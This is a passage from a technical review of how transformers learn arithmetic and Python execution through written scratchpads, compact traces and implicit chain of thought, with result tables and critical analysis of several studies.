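3. 40,000 examples, of which 60% were longer multiplications and the rest were addition and subtraction.
4. 50,000 examples, of which 45% were long divisions, 35% multiplications and 20% additions and subtractions.

An earlier run combined a different curriculum with the old division format and scored 4%. Kasliwal takes this as evidence that a curriculum can't make up for a bad format. But the 4% is one correct answer out of 25 on a development test, while the 86.7% comes from the larger test and covers only single-digit divisors. The table compares accuracy on the same 25 divisions. The mixture network has four alternative feed-forward networks in each layer and uses two of them for each token.

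| Division format and training | Standard network | Mixture network |
|---|---|---|
| Old format, no curriculum, 100,000 steps | 8% | 8% |
| Old format, earlier curriculum, 100,000 steps | 4% | 20% |
| Digit-by-digit format, four-stage curriculum, up to 30,000 steps | 56% | 60% |
| Digit-by-digit format, no curriculum | Not run | Not run |

The fairer comparison is therefore between 4% and 56%, or between 20% and 60% for the mixture network. These gaps are large even for a test of 25 problems, where Kasliwal puts the margin of error at about 19 percentage points either way. The successful runs were also shorter, so extra training doesn't explain their advantage.

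The format probably accounts for much of the improvement, since the earlier curriculum did little or nothing for the standard network. But the new format might work only after the model has practised subtraction and the multiplication table, which the four-stage curriculum taught first. Training on the new format with all operations mixed together would test this. The four-stage curriculum also ended with division examples, so the models had just been practising division when they reached their best scores.

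Kasliwal trained each version from one random starting point, so the results don't show how much accuracy would vary from run to run. He also chose the best checkpoints by their scores on the development test, which may have inflated those scores slightly. Factors other than the format also had large effects. When he gave each short problem its own padded training sequence, overall accuracy fell from 40% to 1%, because the model saw less than a fifth as many useful tokens in the same number of steps.

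The larger test sampled each token from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most probable one. This makes errors likely in long traces. A model that gives the right token a 99% probability every time would complete 80 tokens without an error only 45% of the time. The scores may therefore understate how well the models can multiply and divide.

Between steps 30,000 and 50,000, the training file ran out and started again from the first stage, which contained only addition and subtraction, and the networks lost much of their ability to divide. The standard network's accuracy on single-digit divisors fell from 86.7% to zero, while its accuracy on additions of up to three digits rose from 93% to 99%. The mixture network fell from 253 correct answers to 5 on single-digit divisors, but only from 81 to 54 on two-digit ones. It's not clear why accuracy fell more on the easier problems.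 Kasliwal recommends keeping some examples of every operation in each training batch, but he didn't test this either.

### Removing the written products

A model can also learn from written partial products and then gradually stop writing them. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, called the result implicit chain of thought. They started with a model that wrote every step, then removed more and more from the start of the trace as training continued. The table shows this for 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408, with the digits of every number reversed.

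| Stage | What the model learns to write after `2 1 × 4 3 =` |
|---|---|
| 0 | `8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4` |
| 1 | `4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4` |
| 3 | `0 6 3 = 8 0 4` |
| 5 | `3 = 8 0 4` |
| 6 | `= 8 0 4` |

The main multiplication experiments removed eight tokens after each pass through the training data. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 117 million parameters), using 808,000 training examples for each number length.

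| Digits in each number | Tokens in the full trace | Accuracy with all steps written | Accuracy after ordinary direct training | Accuracy after gradual removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

On nine-digit numbers, the model was 11 times as fast without the written steps as with them. On eleven-digit numbers, it still needed some of the steps, but removing others made it four times as fast with accuracy above 70%.

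The perfect scores with written steps also show that a fairly small transformer can learn a format like the one Kasliwal proposed. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, followed the same setup and give a full trace for 8331 × 5015. In normal digit order, the trace begins with 41655 + 83310, followed by the running total, 124965, in brackets. Another running total follows the next product, so the last step only has to add two numbers. GPT-2 Small is larger than Kasliwal's networks and wrote its digits in reverse, so these results don't show how much the running totals helped.

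Gradual removal was fragile. Deng and colleagues had to reset part of the training algorithm each time they removed tokens, and they occasionally removed a few extra tokens early to make the change less abrupt. In tests with seven-digit numbers, training failed if they left out either measure or removed 16 tokens at a time. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random starting point, and one failed. The method can therefore reach the 99% in the table, but it does not do so every time.

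Removing tokens from the end of the trace also worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model can spread the work of the early steps across all the input positions. The later steps depend on the earlier ones, and the model has only a few positions left for them before it starts the answer.

Nye and colleagues removed the whole scratchpad at once and saw no such lasting benefit for addition. The multiplication results suggest that a model can still use what it learned from written steps after they are gone, if training removes them gradually enough.

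GPT-2 Small's 12 layers were enough for five-digit multiplication, since it reached 95% with gradual removal. It scored only 10% with the earlier method in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), in which one network learned to imitate the internal states of another that wrote its steps. GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers, reached 96% with that method, and the paper suggests that a model needs enough layers for the intermediate calculations.

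### How a model multiplies without written products

Bai and colleagues studied the smallest network for which gradual removal worked on four-digit numbers. It had two layers with four attention heads each, and it reached 100% accuracy after training from random weights on 80,800 examples. When trained only on questions and answers, the same network got about 1% of the products right, and so did a 12-layer network.

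To follow what the successful model does, it helps to arrange the multiplication by columns. Write the digits of the two numbers as aᵢ and bⱼ, counting from 0 at the ones place. The product aᵢbⱼ belongs in column i + j. The total for column k, which the paper writes ĉₖ, is the sum of its products and the carry from the column before. The last digit of ĉₖ is the answer digit, and the rest is the next carry. For 983 × 43, this gives:

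| Column | Products | Carry in | Total ĉₖ | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tens | 8 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 36 | 0 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 9 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 59 | 3 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
| Thousands | 9 × 4 = 36 | 6 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Ten thousands | None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The middle columns are the hardest. When both numbers have four digits, the thousands digit of the answer depends on four products in its own column and a carry that involves six more, so it can depend on all eight input digits. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency because the model has to combine information from many separate positions.

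In the successful model, most first-layer attention heads combine information from just two digits, one from each number. The model stores the result at an earlier position in the text. When it writes an answer digit, second-layer heads read the positions that hold the products needed for that digit. For the hundreds digit, for example, they read the positions that hold a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, as well as others that hold the products needed for the carry.

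Three kinds of evidence support this account. Attention patterns show which tokens the model attends to. Probes recover ĉₖ from its internal states much more accurately than from those of the model trained without steps. When the researchers changed one digit of a problem, the model's predictions for later answer digits changed as they should, whereas the model trained without steps missed many of these dependencies for the middle digits. However, the model doesn't represent products internally as they are written in the trace. It represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other.

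The model trained without steps first learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck before the model finds the long-range connections. To test this, they trained the same two-layer network to predict ĉₖ from its attention heads while it learned to write the answer. The network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps.

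This shows that two layers are enough for the calculation and that the difficulty lies in learning it. It's weaker evidence that distance makes the calculation hard to learn. The extra training gave the model the correct total for every column, which is much the same information a scratchpad contains. That could help with any calculation that has hidden intermediate values, even if all the digits were close together.

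### The dispute over distant digits

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and asking a transformer for the answer, not from multiplication itself. Long multiplication on paper needs only neighbouring digits at each step.

Wei arranged the digit products of two binary numbers in a grid, with aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j. At every step, each value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left. The product aᵢbⱼ therefore reaches the first column after j steps, in row i + j, its place in the answer. In the first column, each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row. Each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of the cells next to it.

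A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. When applied repeatedly, it correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers, up to 4,096 bits long. A small transformer given the same grid also learned to predict single steps perfectly, but failed on larger grids when it had to apply the rule repeatedly.

This is good evidence that multiplication has a simple local procedure, but it doesn't contradict much of what Bai and colleagues found. Wei accepts that the dependency is real for a transformer that reads the numbers as a sequence. His grid also starts with every digit product already calculated and in a fixed place, and pairing the digits is much of what Bai's model had to learn. Carries still travel a long way in Wei's system, one cell at a time. The largest multiplications took 4,106 steps, whereas Bai's model had two layers for each token.

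Wei's training also resembles a scratchpad more than direct prediction. He gave his network the correct grid at many points during a multiplication, and it learned to produce the next one. Its success supports the idea that small steps are easy to learn, as in Kasliwal's long division. Wei tested only binary numbers and notes that decimal numbers may need a more elaborate representation.

Some transformers learn to multiply decimal numbers written in a line without producing any intermediate values. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% on four-digit multiplication after training on a mixture of shorter and longer problems. So the failure Bai and colleagues describe depends partly on training data and model size.

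Whether a step is too large may also depend on how the answer is spaced. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplications with no written steps. Without spaces between the digits, it got 1% of the answers right. With a space between every two digits, its best run reached 89%, and two others reached 80% and 78%. The model still learned the middle digits last.

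The spaces contain no products or carries, but each one gives the model an extra forward pass before it writes the next digit. Satariyan and colleagues found that the model prepares the digit at these spaces. When they ordered its internal states at a space by the incoming carry, the states formed a ring, and the position on the ring corresponded to the size of the carry.

They then replaced the state at one space with the state from another problem, which usually had the same sum of products in that column but a different carry. For the thousands digit, the model wrote the digit implied by the new carry in up to 84% of cases, even though its last layer could still use the rest of the original problem. This shows that the model uses the stored value. That value could be the carry alone or the column total ĉₖ; the test doesn't distinguish them. Replacing the state there changed the digit much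 less often for some other columns.

If this result holds up, long-range connections alone can't explain the 1% accuracy, because adding spaces moves the digits further apart. But Satariyan and colleagues trained the version without spaces only once and tested only one network size. They think the spaces help because each one gives the model a place to work out the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. The extra computation or the more regular layout could also be responsible. They plan to try spaces in only the question or only the answer, which would help separate these explanations.

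## Training a model to write out Python execution line by line

People have to design the steps of each arithmetic scratchpad by hand. For polynomials, Nye and colleagues used a format in which the model writes the value of each term and then the total. This format raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters from 31.8% to 50.7%, but it is no use for other tasks. A computer program already specifies its steps, and software can record them as the program runs. A model that could write such a record for any program could in principle carry out long addition, long division or any other procedure without a special format for each.

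### The trace of a small program

Nye and colleagues define a program's trace as the lines of code in the order in which they run, with the values of the local variables after each line. The values appear as a JSON dictionary, a common text format that pairs each name with its value. One of their example programs doubles its input twice. The notes after the # signs explain each line and are not part of the program:

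```
def f(v0):         # v0 is the input
  v0 += 0          # adding 0 changes nothing
  v4 = 2           # the number of rounds left
  while v4 > 0:    # repeat until none are left
    v4 -= 1        # count off one round
    v0 *= 2        # double the value
  return v0        # hand back the result

output = f(8)      # run f on the number 8
```

In direct prediction, the model has to write 32 straight after reading this. With a trace, it writes the first two columns of the table below.

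| Line that runs | State afterwards | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|
| `def f(v0):` | `{"f": "<callable_object f>"}` | The program now has a function called f |
| `output = f(8)` | `{"v0": 8}` | The input 8 becomes v0 |
| `v0 += 0` | `{"v0": 8}` | 8 + 0 |
| `v4 = 2` | `{"v0": 8, "v4": 2}` | There is a second variable |
| `while v4 > 0:` | `{"v0": 8, "v4": 2}` | 2 > 0, so the loop begins |
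| `v4 -= 1` | `{"v0": 8, "v4": 1}` | 2 − 1 |
| `v0 *= 2` | `{"v0": 16, "v4": 1}` | 8 × 2 |
| `while v4 > 0:` | `{"v0": 16, "v4": 1}` | 1 > 0, so the loop runs again |
| `v4 -= 1` | `{"v0": 16, "v4": 0}` | 1 − 1 |
| `v0 *= 2` | `{"v0": 32, "v4": 0}` | 16 × 2 |
| `while v4 > 0:` | `{"v0": 32, "v4": 0}` | 0 is not above 0, so the loop ends |
| `return v0` | `{"f": "<callable_object f>", "output": 32}` | v0 and v4 disappear, and 32 becomes the output |

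The program has eight lines but the trace has twelve, because each round of the loop gets its own lines. Programmers call this unrolling the loop.

For each line of the trace, the model has to choose which line of code runs next and then work out what it does to the variables. The `while` line changes no variables, and the trace doesn't record whether its test was true. The result shows only in whether the next line is `v4 -= 1` or `return v0`, so the model has to compare v4 with 0 in the forward passes that produce the start of that line.

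JSON can't represent every Python value, so Nye and colleagues turn tuples (fixed lists) into ordinary lists and replace functions and programmer-defined objects with a placeholder, as in the first state above. If a program keeps a changing value inside such an object, the state doesn't show that value, and the model has to work it out from earlier lines.

The size of a step depends on how the programmer wrote the line. `v0 *= 2` is one multiplication, but a single line of Python can also sort a list, and the trace then gives only the sorted list. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) tried splitting large steps into smaller ones for Meta's Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters and learned from traces much like Nye's. Rahmani rewrote only the programs that the model had got wrong, turning nested expressions into separate assignments and some string operations into loops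 over single characters. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.4% on CruxEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, but only from 91.4% to 92% on programs from another benchmark, HumanEval. These scores could hardly have fallen, since the programs that the model had got right were left unchanged. The rewriting also made some traces too long for the model to finish.

### Synthetic programs

Nye and colleagues first tested the format on artificial programs like f, built from small integers, simple `while` loops and `if` statements. They used 400 programs for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing, each with three random inputs from 0 to 9. The model had 137 billion parameters.

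| | Direct prediction | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% (relaxed scoring) |
| Fine-tuned on the training programs | 20% | 41.5% |

After fine-tuning, writing out the trace doubled the model's accuracy, even though the model had to write far more tokens and could make a mistake at any of them. In a workshop version of their paper, Nye and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that each step is easier to predict.

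The 26.5% depends on a change to the scoring. Normally, an answer counts only if the last state gives the right value under the name `output`. The model that learned from examples in the prompt wrote `v0` instead in almost every trace, so its accuracy under the normal rule was close to zero. For a program that adds 2 to 8, doubles the result and multiplies it by 1, it correctly reached 20 but ended with `"v0": 20`. Nye and colleagues therefore accepted the right value under `v0`.

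The relaxed rule gives a fair idea of how often the model calculated correctly, and direct prediction involves no variable names to get wrong. But the fault goes beyond formatting. When a Python function returns, its own variables disappear and the line that called it receives the result. In the trace that Nye and colleagues print, the model also left out the line `output = f(8)` near the start and listed v0 as a variable before the call had created it. It followed the arithmetic inside the function but not the call and the return. The normal rule applied to the fine-tuned model, so the 26.5% and the 41.5% are not quite comparable.

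Even the fine-tuned model failed on more than half of these programs, most of which a beginner could work through on paper. The training set may have been too small. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) trained a transformer on traces of randomly generated programs and reports 100% token-level accuracy on human-written programs. Those programs are in a restricted language called MicroPy and have to fit in a fixed context window, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary Python. Still, it suggests that randomly generated programs can teach a model to execute human-written ones if they cover every operation in the language.

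### Human-written programs

The main test used MBPP, a set of 1,000 programming problems that Austin and colleagues introduced. Each problem has a description in English, a correct Python program and three inputs with their outputs. The programs work with text, lists and dictionaries as well as numbers, and some use recursion or call libraries. Nye and colleagues trained on 374 of the problems and tested on 212.

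They scored the models per example (one program with one input) and per task (one program with all three of its inputs). A task counts as correct only if the model gets all three right. In the table, "model-written" refers to about 17,000 extra programs, "CodeNet" to programs submitted as solutions to online coding problems, and "single lines" to examples of what one line of Python does.

| Method and training data | Tasks: right answers | Tasks: right traces | Examples: right answers | Examples: right traces |
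|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, MBPP | 10.3% | – | 22.0% | – |
| Direct, MBPP + model-written | 5.1% | – | 12.3% | – |
| Trace, MBPP | 5.1% | 0.9% | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| Trace, MBPP + model-written | 17.3% | 13.1% | 35.5% | 26.8% |
| Trace, the same + single lines | 23.4% | 21.5% | 43.5% | 40.2% |
| Trace, the same + CodeNet | 25.2% | 22.0% | 45.3% | 42.1% |
| Trace, the same + both | 26.6% | 24.6% | 46.0% | 41.9% |

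With only the 374 original programs, direct prediction solved about 22 tasks and the trace model about 11, but the trace model got slightly more individual examples right. Nearly half of direct prediction's correct answers came from tasks where it got all three examples right, compared with about a fifth of the trace model's. This could be because a model that guesses what a function is for, such as testing whether a number is prime, tends to get all of its outputs right together. A model that writes a trace has to work through the lines again for each input, and one mistake can make it fail the whole task.

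At this stage, only 6.7% of the trace model's traces were completely correct, so most of its right answers came after traces that contained errors. It probably also had fewer training examples than the model trained on answers alone, because Nye and colleagues discarded examples that exceeded the model's context window of 1,024 tokens, and adding a trace makes an example longer.

### What each source of training data adds

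To get more programs, Nye and colleagues had the 137-billion-parameter model, before any fine-tuning, write 80 candidate solutions to each of the 374 training problems. They ran every candidate on the original three inputs and discarded those that crashed. A candidate that solves its problem incorrectly is still useful, because its trace correctly records what the program does.

Training on the new programs more than tripled the number of tasks that the trace model solved, but halved the number that direct prediction solved. Nye and colleagues report this contrast without explaining it. There were about 45 new programs on average for each set of three inputs, so the model couldn't infer the output from the input alone and had to use the code. That would help a model learn what individual lines do. But the new programs could mislead a model that guesses a function's purpose from how it looks,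 because a faulty solution often resembles a correct one but returns something else. Such guesses would have worked well on the test programs, which were all correct solutions. Training a direct model on only the correct new programs would test this explanation.

The other two sources differ in what a model can learn from them.

| Source | Size | One example contains | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
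| Model-written programs | About 17,000 programs | A full trace on one of the original inputs | Many programs for the same inputs, in the format of the test |
| Single lines | About 9 million examples | Some variables, one line of code, and the variables afterwards | The effect of one line |
| CodeNet | 670,904 traces | A full trace of a program that someone submitted, right or wrong | Control flow (the order in which lines run) in varied human-written programs |

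The single-line examples contain no intermediate steps. One gives b = 15 and the line `b = b // 2`, and the model has to write b = 7. Another gives the text 'aabbcd' and asks for the set of its letters. Unlike these examples, the CodeNet programs show which line runs next, and the one that Nye and colleagues print has several nested `if` statements. When a CodeNet program crashed, the researchers added the error message to the end of the trace so the model could also learn when execution stops early.

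Nye and colleagues trained on these sources first and then on the model-written programs. Adding only the single-line examples raised task accuracy from 17.3% to 23.4%, and adding only CodeNet raised it to 25.2%. The single-line examples don't cover control flow, so the improvement from them suggests that many of the earlier failures came from predicting the effect of a line incorrectly.

Adding the single lines to CodeNet brought only another 1.4 percentage points, or about three tasks, and the share of correct traces per example fell slightly, from 42.1% to 41.9%. The single lines may add nothing once a model has trained on enough full traces, which also show what each line does. The experiment didn't equalise the amount of data or training, so its results don't show how the sources rank.

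Nye and colleagues did not train a direct model on CodeNet or the single lines, so the gap between 26.6% and the best direct result, 10.3%, reflects both the traces and the extra data. The models that scored 17.3% and 5.1% were trained on the same programs, but the direct model, at 5.1%, did worse than a direct model trained on less data.

Later projects used larger versions of much the same sources. *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) started with the single-line examples as the easiest stage, then moved on to code from the official Python tutorial, and then to altered versions of CodeNet programs. The paper considered complete real-world programs too difficult a starting point.

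*CWM* (2025), the report on Meta's Code World Model, describes traces of more than 120 million Python functions, with inputs from another language model and automatic input generators. The team also had a model write 262,000 solutions to programming contest problems and kept a balance of correct and incorrect ones. A third source was the test suites of real software projects, in which functions call other functions across many files. In a trial with 8-billion-parameter models, adding traces to the training data raised output-prediction accuracy on CruxEval from 44.6% to 73.9%.

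### Direct prediction with more data

Giving both methods plenty of data is a better test of the traces themselves. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) collected about 300,000 Python functions, with an average of six inputs each, for *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, either to predict outputs directly or to write traces in Nye's format.

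| Llama 3.1 8B | CruxEval | MBPP functions with nested loops |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 37.8% | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned on direct prediction | 49.3% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned on Nye's traces | 78.7% | 64.5% |

Direct prediction improved with training here, unlike in Nye's experiment with model-written programs. The functions came from ordinary code and the new material included fresh inputs, which fits the idea that faulty programs hurt direct prediction in Nye's experiment. This support is weak because the models and data also differ in many other ways. Traces kept a large advantage on both benchmarks, although the benchmark with nested loops has fewer than 100 functions.

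Current models still depend on writing out their working, though they can do so without a fixed format. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 400 cases from Python and C++ programs, without letting it run any code. It was right 74.8% of the time with reasoning set to high and 25.2% with reasoning at the minimum. For final outputs on short runs, the figures were 93.0% and 46.2%. The comparison is between settings that OpenAI provides, so it doesn't show what the model wrote in its reasoning or whether that resembled a trace.

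Reasoning in ordinary language can also be more accurate than writing a full trace. On CruxEval, the finished Code World Model scored 94.3% with ordinary-language reasoning and 87.7% with a full trace, though the reasoning took more than twice as many tokens. Before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, the trace scored higher, at 87.3% to 83.3%. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for solving mathematics and coding problems by reasoning in ordinary language, which probably explains why only the reasoning score improved much.

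### Only short traces counted

MBPP has 500 test tasks, but Nye and colleagues scored only 212 of them. Their model could write at most 512 tokens, so they excluded every task whose true trace exceeded that limit for any of the three inputs. They regarded the length limit as a separate problem from whether a model can learn to trace.

The limit excludes even very simple programs if their traces are long. If f started with v4 = 20 instead of 2, the individual steps would differ only in having larger numbers, but the trace would have 66 lines, leaving fewer than eight tokens for each line and its state. The 212 tasks therefore contain few long loops, and the scores show little about whether a model can keep a long trace correct.

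The selection also favours the trace model, because direct prediction needs room only for the answer. If all 288 excluded tasks count as failures, the best trace model solved about 11.3% of the 500. Direct prediction would score 10.3% on the full set if it did as well on the excluded tasks as on the others. It would probably do worse on them, since longer runs are harder to predict in one step, but much of the trace model's apparent advantage still depends on which tasks are counted.

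Larger context windows have reduced this problem. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens. Rahmani gave the Code World Model a similar limit and counted unfinished traces as failures. On CruxEval, 0.8% of traces hit the token limit before finishing and 14.2% gave a wrong answer. On the HumanEval programs, the figures were 4.1% and 4.5%. Training data is still skewed towards short runs. Meta's team kept traces for only 33,000 of its 262,000 contest solutions, after dropping any trace with more than 10,000 executed lines or more than a megabyte of data.

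Recording fewer states also saves space. *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model insert `print` statements after important assignments and before a function returns, but never inside a loop. For f, the trace could go straight from v4 = 2 to v0 = 32. The model can still work through the loop in the free-text reasoning it writes before each recorded value.

Wang and colleagues also change the training so that the model learns from its own attempts as well as from correct traces. The model writes several complete attempts at the same program, and the Python interpreter supplies the true value at each recorded point. A correct value earns a reward of 1 plus the fraction of later recorded values that are also correct. With three recorded points, a correct first value earns 2 if both later values are right and 1 if both are wrong. A second part of the reward compares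 each value with those in the other attempts.

Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% on CruxEval, compared with 86.0% for an earlier model of the same size whose training rewarded only the final answer. They claim that their method effectively rules out right answers from faulty reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on the free text, so a model could still misdescribe a loop and then write the correct value.

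### Executing programs and writing them

Nye and colleagues tested whether learning to execute programs helps a model write them. Their best trace model, trained on all the sources, wrote 80 candidate programs for each MBPP problem from its English description. A problem counted as solved if any candidate passed all three tests. The model solved 54% of the problems, compared with 62% for the original model before any training on traces.

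Nye and colleagues conclude only that the training did not completely disrupt the model's other abilities. The drop may have little to do with traces, because a model trained on one kind of text for long enough often gets worse at others, as Kasliwal's networks did at division.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues avoided this by mixing traces into ordinary training on code, as 5% or 10% of the data. The best mixture, which used a shortened trace format, raised first-attempt accuracy from 56.7% to 58.5% on HumanEval and from 52.2% to 53.0% on MBPP. Other trace formats lowered the HumanEval score, and the researchers conclude that traces brought little improvement in coding. In Meta's trial with smaller models, the traces added 29 points on CruxEval but barely changed the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, which was 18.4% with traces and 18.6% without.

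Writing a program involves deciding which steps would solve a problem, but a trace contains only the steps of an existing program. Execution might help more if the model used it to check its own drafts. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains a model to explain executions in ordinary language, partly because this resembles the reasoning that models already write, and then rewards it for predicting outputs. Another language model turns the recorded traces into these explanations, and the researchers keep only those with the right final output. An explanation can therefore pass the filter with a mistake in the middle, whereas the interpreter guarantees every line of Nye's training data.

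## Full, compact and one-step-at-a-time records of program state

Nye's format repeats every variable after every line, even if the line didn't change it. Suppose a loop has k variables and runs n times, with L lines in each pass. If copying a line of code takes a tokens and writing a variable's name and value takes v tokens, the trace takes n × L × (a + k × v) tokens. A record that lists only the values that change, with c changes in each pass, takes n × (L × a + c × v) tokens.

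If a two-line loop runs 100 times and changes two of its ten variables in each pass, a full record, which lists every variable after each line, takes 12,000 tokens at 10 tokens per line of code and 5 per variable. A compact record, which lists only the variables that changed, takes 3,000. Only the compact record fits within the 8,192-token limit used by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues. Copied code takes up 2,000 tokens in both records, which is two-thirds of the compact one.

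Lists take up more space. If a loop runs for n passes of L lines each and every pass adds an item to a list, the list has about n/2 items on average, so a full record copies about L × n²/2 items. A record that lists only changes still copies the whole list once per pass, or about n²/2 items. For long lists in loops with few lines, this doesn't shorten the record much.

### One program in three forms

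Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared the full record with two others. The compact scratchpad lists only changed variables. The dynamic scratchpad keeps a single state, which the model replaces at each step. The program below finds the largest of three numbers and adds its input:

```
def g(m):
  best = 0
  for x in (5, 3, 5):
    best = max(best, x)
  return best + m
```

For g(2), all three records start from m=2. The table shows the records in simplified notation, where "item" is the position in the list of three numbers.

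| | Line that runs | Full | Compact | Dynamic (replaces the row above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `best = 0` | m=2, best=0 | best=0 | m=2, best=0 |
| 2 | `for x in (5, 3, 5):` | m=2, best=0, x=5 | x=5 | m=2, best=0, x=5, item 1 |
| 3 | `best = max(best, x)` | m=2, best=5, x=5 | best=5 | m=2, best=5, x=5, item 1 |
| 4 | `for x in (5, 3, 5):` | m=2, best=5, x=3 | x=3 | m=2, best=5, x=3, item 2 |
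| 5 | `best = max(best, x)` | m=2, best=5, x=3 | nothing | m=2, best=5, x=3, item 2 |
| 6 | `for x in (5, 3, 5):` | m=2, best=5, x=5 | x=5 | m=2, best=5, x=5, item 3 |
| 7 | `best = max(best, x)` | m=2, best=5, x=5 | nothing | m=2, best=5, x=5, item 3 |
| 8 | `for x in (5, 3, 5):` | m=2, best=5, x=5 | nothing | m=2, best=5, x=5 |
| 9 | `return best + m` | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Before the return value, the full record contains 23 values and the compact one contains 5. In the full record, the row above has every value the next line uses, but the model has to copy `m` eight times without a mistake. In the compact record, the model has to look back for values that haven't changed. To work out `best + m`, it must find `best` in row 3 and `m` in the starting state, and check that no later row has replaced them.

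The dynamic record takes 29 entries in this example, more than the full record, but the model never has more than four in its context at once. Each prompt contains the program and the current state, and the model writes the next state, which goes into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out earlier states, so any information missing from the current state is lost.

Rows 3 and 7 show why this matters. In both, the same line has just run and all three variables have the same values, but the loop continues with x=3 after row 3 and ends after row 7. Python keeps the position in a loop inside an iterator, an object that isn't one of the program's variables. A model with the full or compact record can count the earlier passes, but the current state alone doesn't include them, so Armengol-Estapé and colleagues read the position from Python's internal memory and add it to the state.

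Besides positions in loops, the recorded state omits whether two names refer to the same list. After `b = a`, where `a` is a list, an item added through one name also appears under the other. But a state with `a=[1]` and `b=[1]` looks the same whether the program has one list or two. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues leave this problem to future work and suggest giving each object an identifying number.

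### Smaller steps than a line

The researchers got inputs for their functions by having Llama 3 8B write unit tests and by fuzzing, which means trying many automatically generated values. They discarded inputs that caused errors and kept those that caused more of the code to run.

The tracer can also record steps smaller than a line. Python translates each line into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that pass values through a temporary store called the stack. For example, `return text.find(",")` becomes five instructions: fetch the text, fetch its find method, fetch the comma, call the method, and return the result. A trace at this level has to include the stack, because the intermediate values aren't stored in named variables.

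The study covers three trace granularities: the whole program in one step (direct prediction), one line at a time, and one instruction at a time. It also includes dynamic models trained to predict the state up to ten steps ahead. At test time, such a model makes the jump whose predicted state it assigns the highest probability.

All the models in the table are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The step counts are averages over the runs that a model got right.

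| What the model writes | CruxEval: answers | CruxEval: traces | CruxEval: steps | MBPP: answers | MBPP: traces | MBPP: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 49.3% | – | 1 | 47.3% | – | 1 |
| Full record | 78.7% | 75.5% | 10.8 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 58.2 |
| Compact record | 79.7% | 76.6% | 11.8 | 77.4% | 76.3% | 73.9 |
| Dynamic, one line | 73.3% | 73.3% | 8.3 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.8 |
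| Dynamic, one instruction | 73.5% | 73.5% | 38.8 | 78.5% | 78.5% | 351.3 |
| Dynamic, up to ten lines | 60.8% | 60.8% | 2.9 | 43% | 43% | 15.4 |

On CruxEval's short functions, the full and compact records did about equally well. Discarding the history lowered the score by about five points, even though the current state contained every value that the next line formally needed. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues attribute most of this loss to difficulty picking characters out of strings. When a loop goes through a string, a model that has the previous pass in its context can continue from the last character, but the dynamic model, which lacks that history, has to count from the start each time.

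On the MBPP functions with nested loops, the model using the compact record scored 13 points higher than the one using the full record. The percentages fit a test of 93 cases, so the difference is 12 cases, and the instruction-level model's lead over the compact one is a single case. The test is also weak evidence about iterators, because a fault in the tracer affected nested `for` loops and the researchers rewrote them as `while` loops, in which the position is an ordinary variable.

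Smaller steps helped the dynamic model on MBPP but not on CruxEval. Many MBPP lines combine several calculations, which bytecode splits into separate instructions. The hard steps in CruxEval are mostly calls to Python's built-in string methods, and each call is still a single instruction.

Single-step accuracy seems to favour the dynamic form much more strongly, but the scores for the two trained forms probably measure different things. On CruxEval, the dynamic form predicted 96.3% of states correctly, compared with 86.4% for the full record. Llama scored 10.6% on the same one-line task before training on traces. If errors were independent, eight steps at 96.3% would all be right about 73% of the time, which matches the dynamic model's score on whole programs. Eleven steps at 86.4% would all be right only 20% of the time, yet 75.5% of the full traces were perfect. The full record's errors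 must therefore be concentrated in a minority of traces, as would happen if one wrong value stayed in the text and made later states wrong. Much of the gap between 86.4% and 96.3% may come from such errors.

### Runs of thousands of steps

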